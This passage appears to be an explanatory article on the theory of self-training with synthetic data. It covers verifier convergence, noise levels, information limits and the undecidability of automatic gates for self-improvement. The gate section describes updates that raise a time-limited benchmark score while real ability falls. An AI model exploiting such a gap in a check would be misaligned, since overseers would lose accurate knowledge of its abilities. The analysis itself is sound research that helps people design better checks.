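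ρ^(2k) × (starting distance)²

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. With enough synthetic data, the noise disappears too, and the model converges to θ_c whether or not θ_c is correct. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose the true weight is 10, the model starts at 8 and the verifier's estimate is 11. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 8.6, 9.1, 9.5, 9.8 and 10.02, so five rounds reduce its error from 2 to 0.02. By round ten it has reached 10.7, and it eventually settles at 11. Its error is then 1, which is better than at the start but worse than after five rounds, and the accepted answers give no indication of when to stop.

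Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the best 10% of the generator's images. The generator's FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The verifier had learned from 120 times as many real images as the generator, which makes the large gain less surprising.

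In another test, a small language model wrote news summaries. The researchers verified them using human-written summaries as an answer key, and kept the ones that shared the most words with the key. The model's score rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

If a model verifies its own answers using a frozen copy of its starting version, θ_c is the model's own starting point. The accepted answers lie evenly around its existing predictions, so training on them reproduces those predictions. If the verifier changes along with the model, θ_c moves too. The model then drifts with the sampling noise, and nothing pulls it towards the truth.

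Language models can do better than this when their judgements imply a better θ_c than their usual answers do. Training then moves the answers towards the judgements, as in sharpening, until the two agree. When a model is confidently wrong, its answers and judgements already agree, so this training does not correct the error.

### Why a perfect verifier may not help

A verifier with access to the correct answers can also fail to correct a model. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts an answer only if it is within a distance δ of the correct one. The model adds random noise to its answers, much as a language model varies its wording when sampling.

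Suppose the correct answer is 10, the model's prediction is 12 and the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 11. The amount of noise, measured by its standard deviation, determines what the model can learn:

| Noise | Share of answers accepted | Average accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Less than one in a million | Just under 11 |
| 2 | 24% | 10.2 |
| 20 | 4% | 10.0 |

Sheen and Zhou find that the error is often lowest at an intermediate level of noise. With too little noise, almost all the answers the verifier accepts are to questions the model already got right, so training teaches it little. With too much noise, few answers pass. A confident error is like the first row of the table, so a developer has to make the model try something different or supply the answer from outside.

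Stricter checking doesn't always help. When training updates all the model's weights and enough answers pass, a threshold well below the noise level shrinks the initial error by a roughly constant factor each round. But developers often update only some of the weights to save computing power. Errors in the frozen weights then affect which answers pass, and tightening the threshold reduces the overall error at first but eventually increases it, partly because fewer answers pass.

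### Can a model gain information from its own output?

A common argument against self-improvement is that a model can't learn anything from text it wrote itself. The formal version uses the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be a fact about the world, Y a trained model and Z the text it writes. The text can't contain more information about the fact than the model does, and neither can a successor trained on that text. Sampling at random doesn't change this, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the fact.

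A model cannot fill some coverage gaps with data it generates itself. Suppose it has no information about a person's birthday. Identifying one of 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits of information, and the model could write a million practice questions without gaining any of it. An outside verifier that checks whether a guessed date is right provides only about 0.03 bits on the first guess, because the result is almost certain to be "no", and finding the date this way would take 183 guesses on average. A record of the birthday supplies all 8.5 bits at once, so a teacher or document helps much more than a pass/fail check when the model is missing a fact.

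But mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to use information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in this sense the factors add no information, but someone who needs them still has to calculate them. A model that finds them through a long series of steps could train on the result and later give the answer immediately. It would be better at factoring without having any more information about the world.

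Feng and colleagues found a large amount of such unused ability in a model trained to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, which the matrix completely determines. When the model produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. Eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, so checking their sum could eliminate some wrong candidates without an answer key.

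The argument is therefore correct about facts that the model lacks, but it doesn't rule out better reasoning or recall. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the models that could complete a Wikipedia passage but not answer a direct question about it already had the information. Training on their own text could in principle make that information easier to recall. Reasoning can correct only some confident errors. A model may fix a wrong sum by working it out differently, but it can't detect a wrongly learned date by reasoning if nothing else it knows conflicts with that date.

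### Can an automatic test recognise every improvement?

Self-directed training also needs a gate, a procedure that decides whether to keep each updated model. A gate is sound if it never accepts an update that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can be both if the candidates may be any computer program.

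The proof constructs a candidate program that any gate must decide wrongly on if the gate always reaches a decision. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects a real improvement.

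The theorem still applies to a randomized gate if the gate has to be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. It also applies if the gate's code is hidden, because the program that defeats it exists even if nobody can find it. A gate can easily have one of the two properties, since rejecting everything is sound and accepting everything is complete. A gate that accepts only updates with a formal proof of improvement is also sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

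The proof does not apply to practical systems, because they limit the test. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for at most a million steps, counting any that take longer as failures. A candidate that ran the gate inside itself would exceed this limit, because the gate can take more than a million steps. Checking every candidate is then sound and complete, but only for the score within the time limit.

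That score can rise while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues give an example, adapted here to ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one slow task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only 5 tasks instead of 10. Testing occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

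This second result matters more than the undecidability theorem for pipelines that write training data. These pipelines update a model's weights and use benchmarks of fixed length, so they seldom face a program designed to contradict its own test. But they accept updates based on a limited set of questions, so the model can lose abilities that those questions don't measure.

### Which assumptions fail in targeted repair

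Weakness-targeted pipelines break several assumptions behind these theorems, sometimes in the developer's favour and sometimes not:

| Assumption | Results that rely on it | What happens in targeted repair |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace old data | Shumailov and colleagues | KITE and Xiaomi's system keep other data in the mix, which reduces the risk |
| Nothing selects the synthetic data | Shumailov and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Pipelines select for failures, which can restore rare cases or promote faulty questions |
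| The synthetic answers have a fixed error | Dohmatob and colleagues | A good teacher or verifier can reduce the error |
| Wrong answers are unrelated to the question | Feng and colleagues | Blind spots are systematic, so the theorem is too optimistic |
| The verifier stays the same | Yi and colleagues | A model that judges itself changes as it trains |
| The verifier knows the truth | Sheen and Zhou | Only ground truth comes close, and answer keys contain mistakes |

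Most of the theorems also concern linear models, so their exact rates don't carry over to language models.

Choosing the questions matters most for rare cases. If a developer knows that foreign pensions are a weak topic and raises their share to 20%, the chance that a random batch of 100 questions includes none falls from 37% to about 2 in 10 billion. This protects only topics that someone or something has identified. A batch entirely about tax also contains no examples of anything else, so a model trained only on its known weaknesses could develop new ones elsewhere. General training data reduce that risk, and regression tests can detect the damage only if they cover the abilities at risk.
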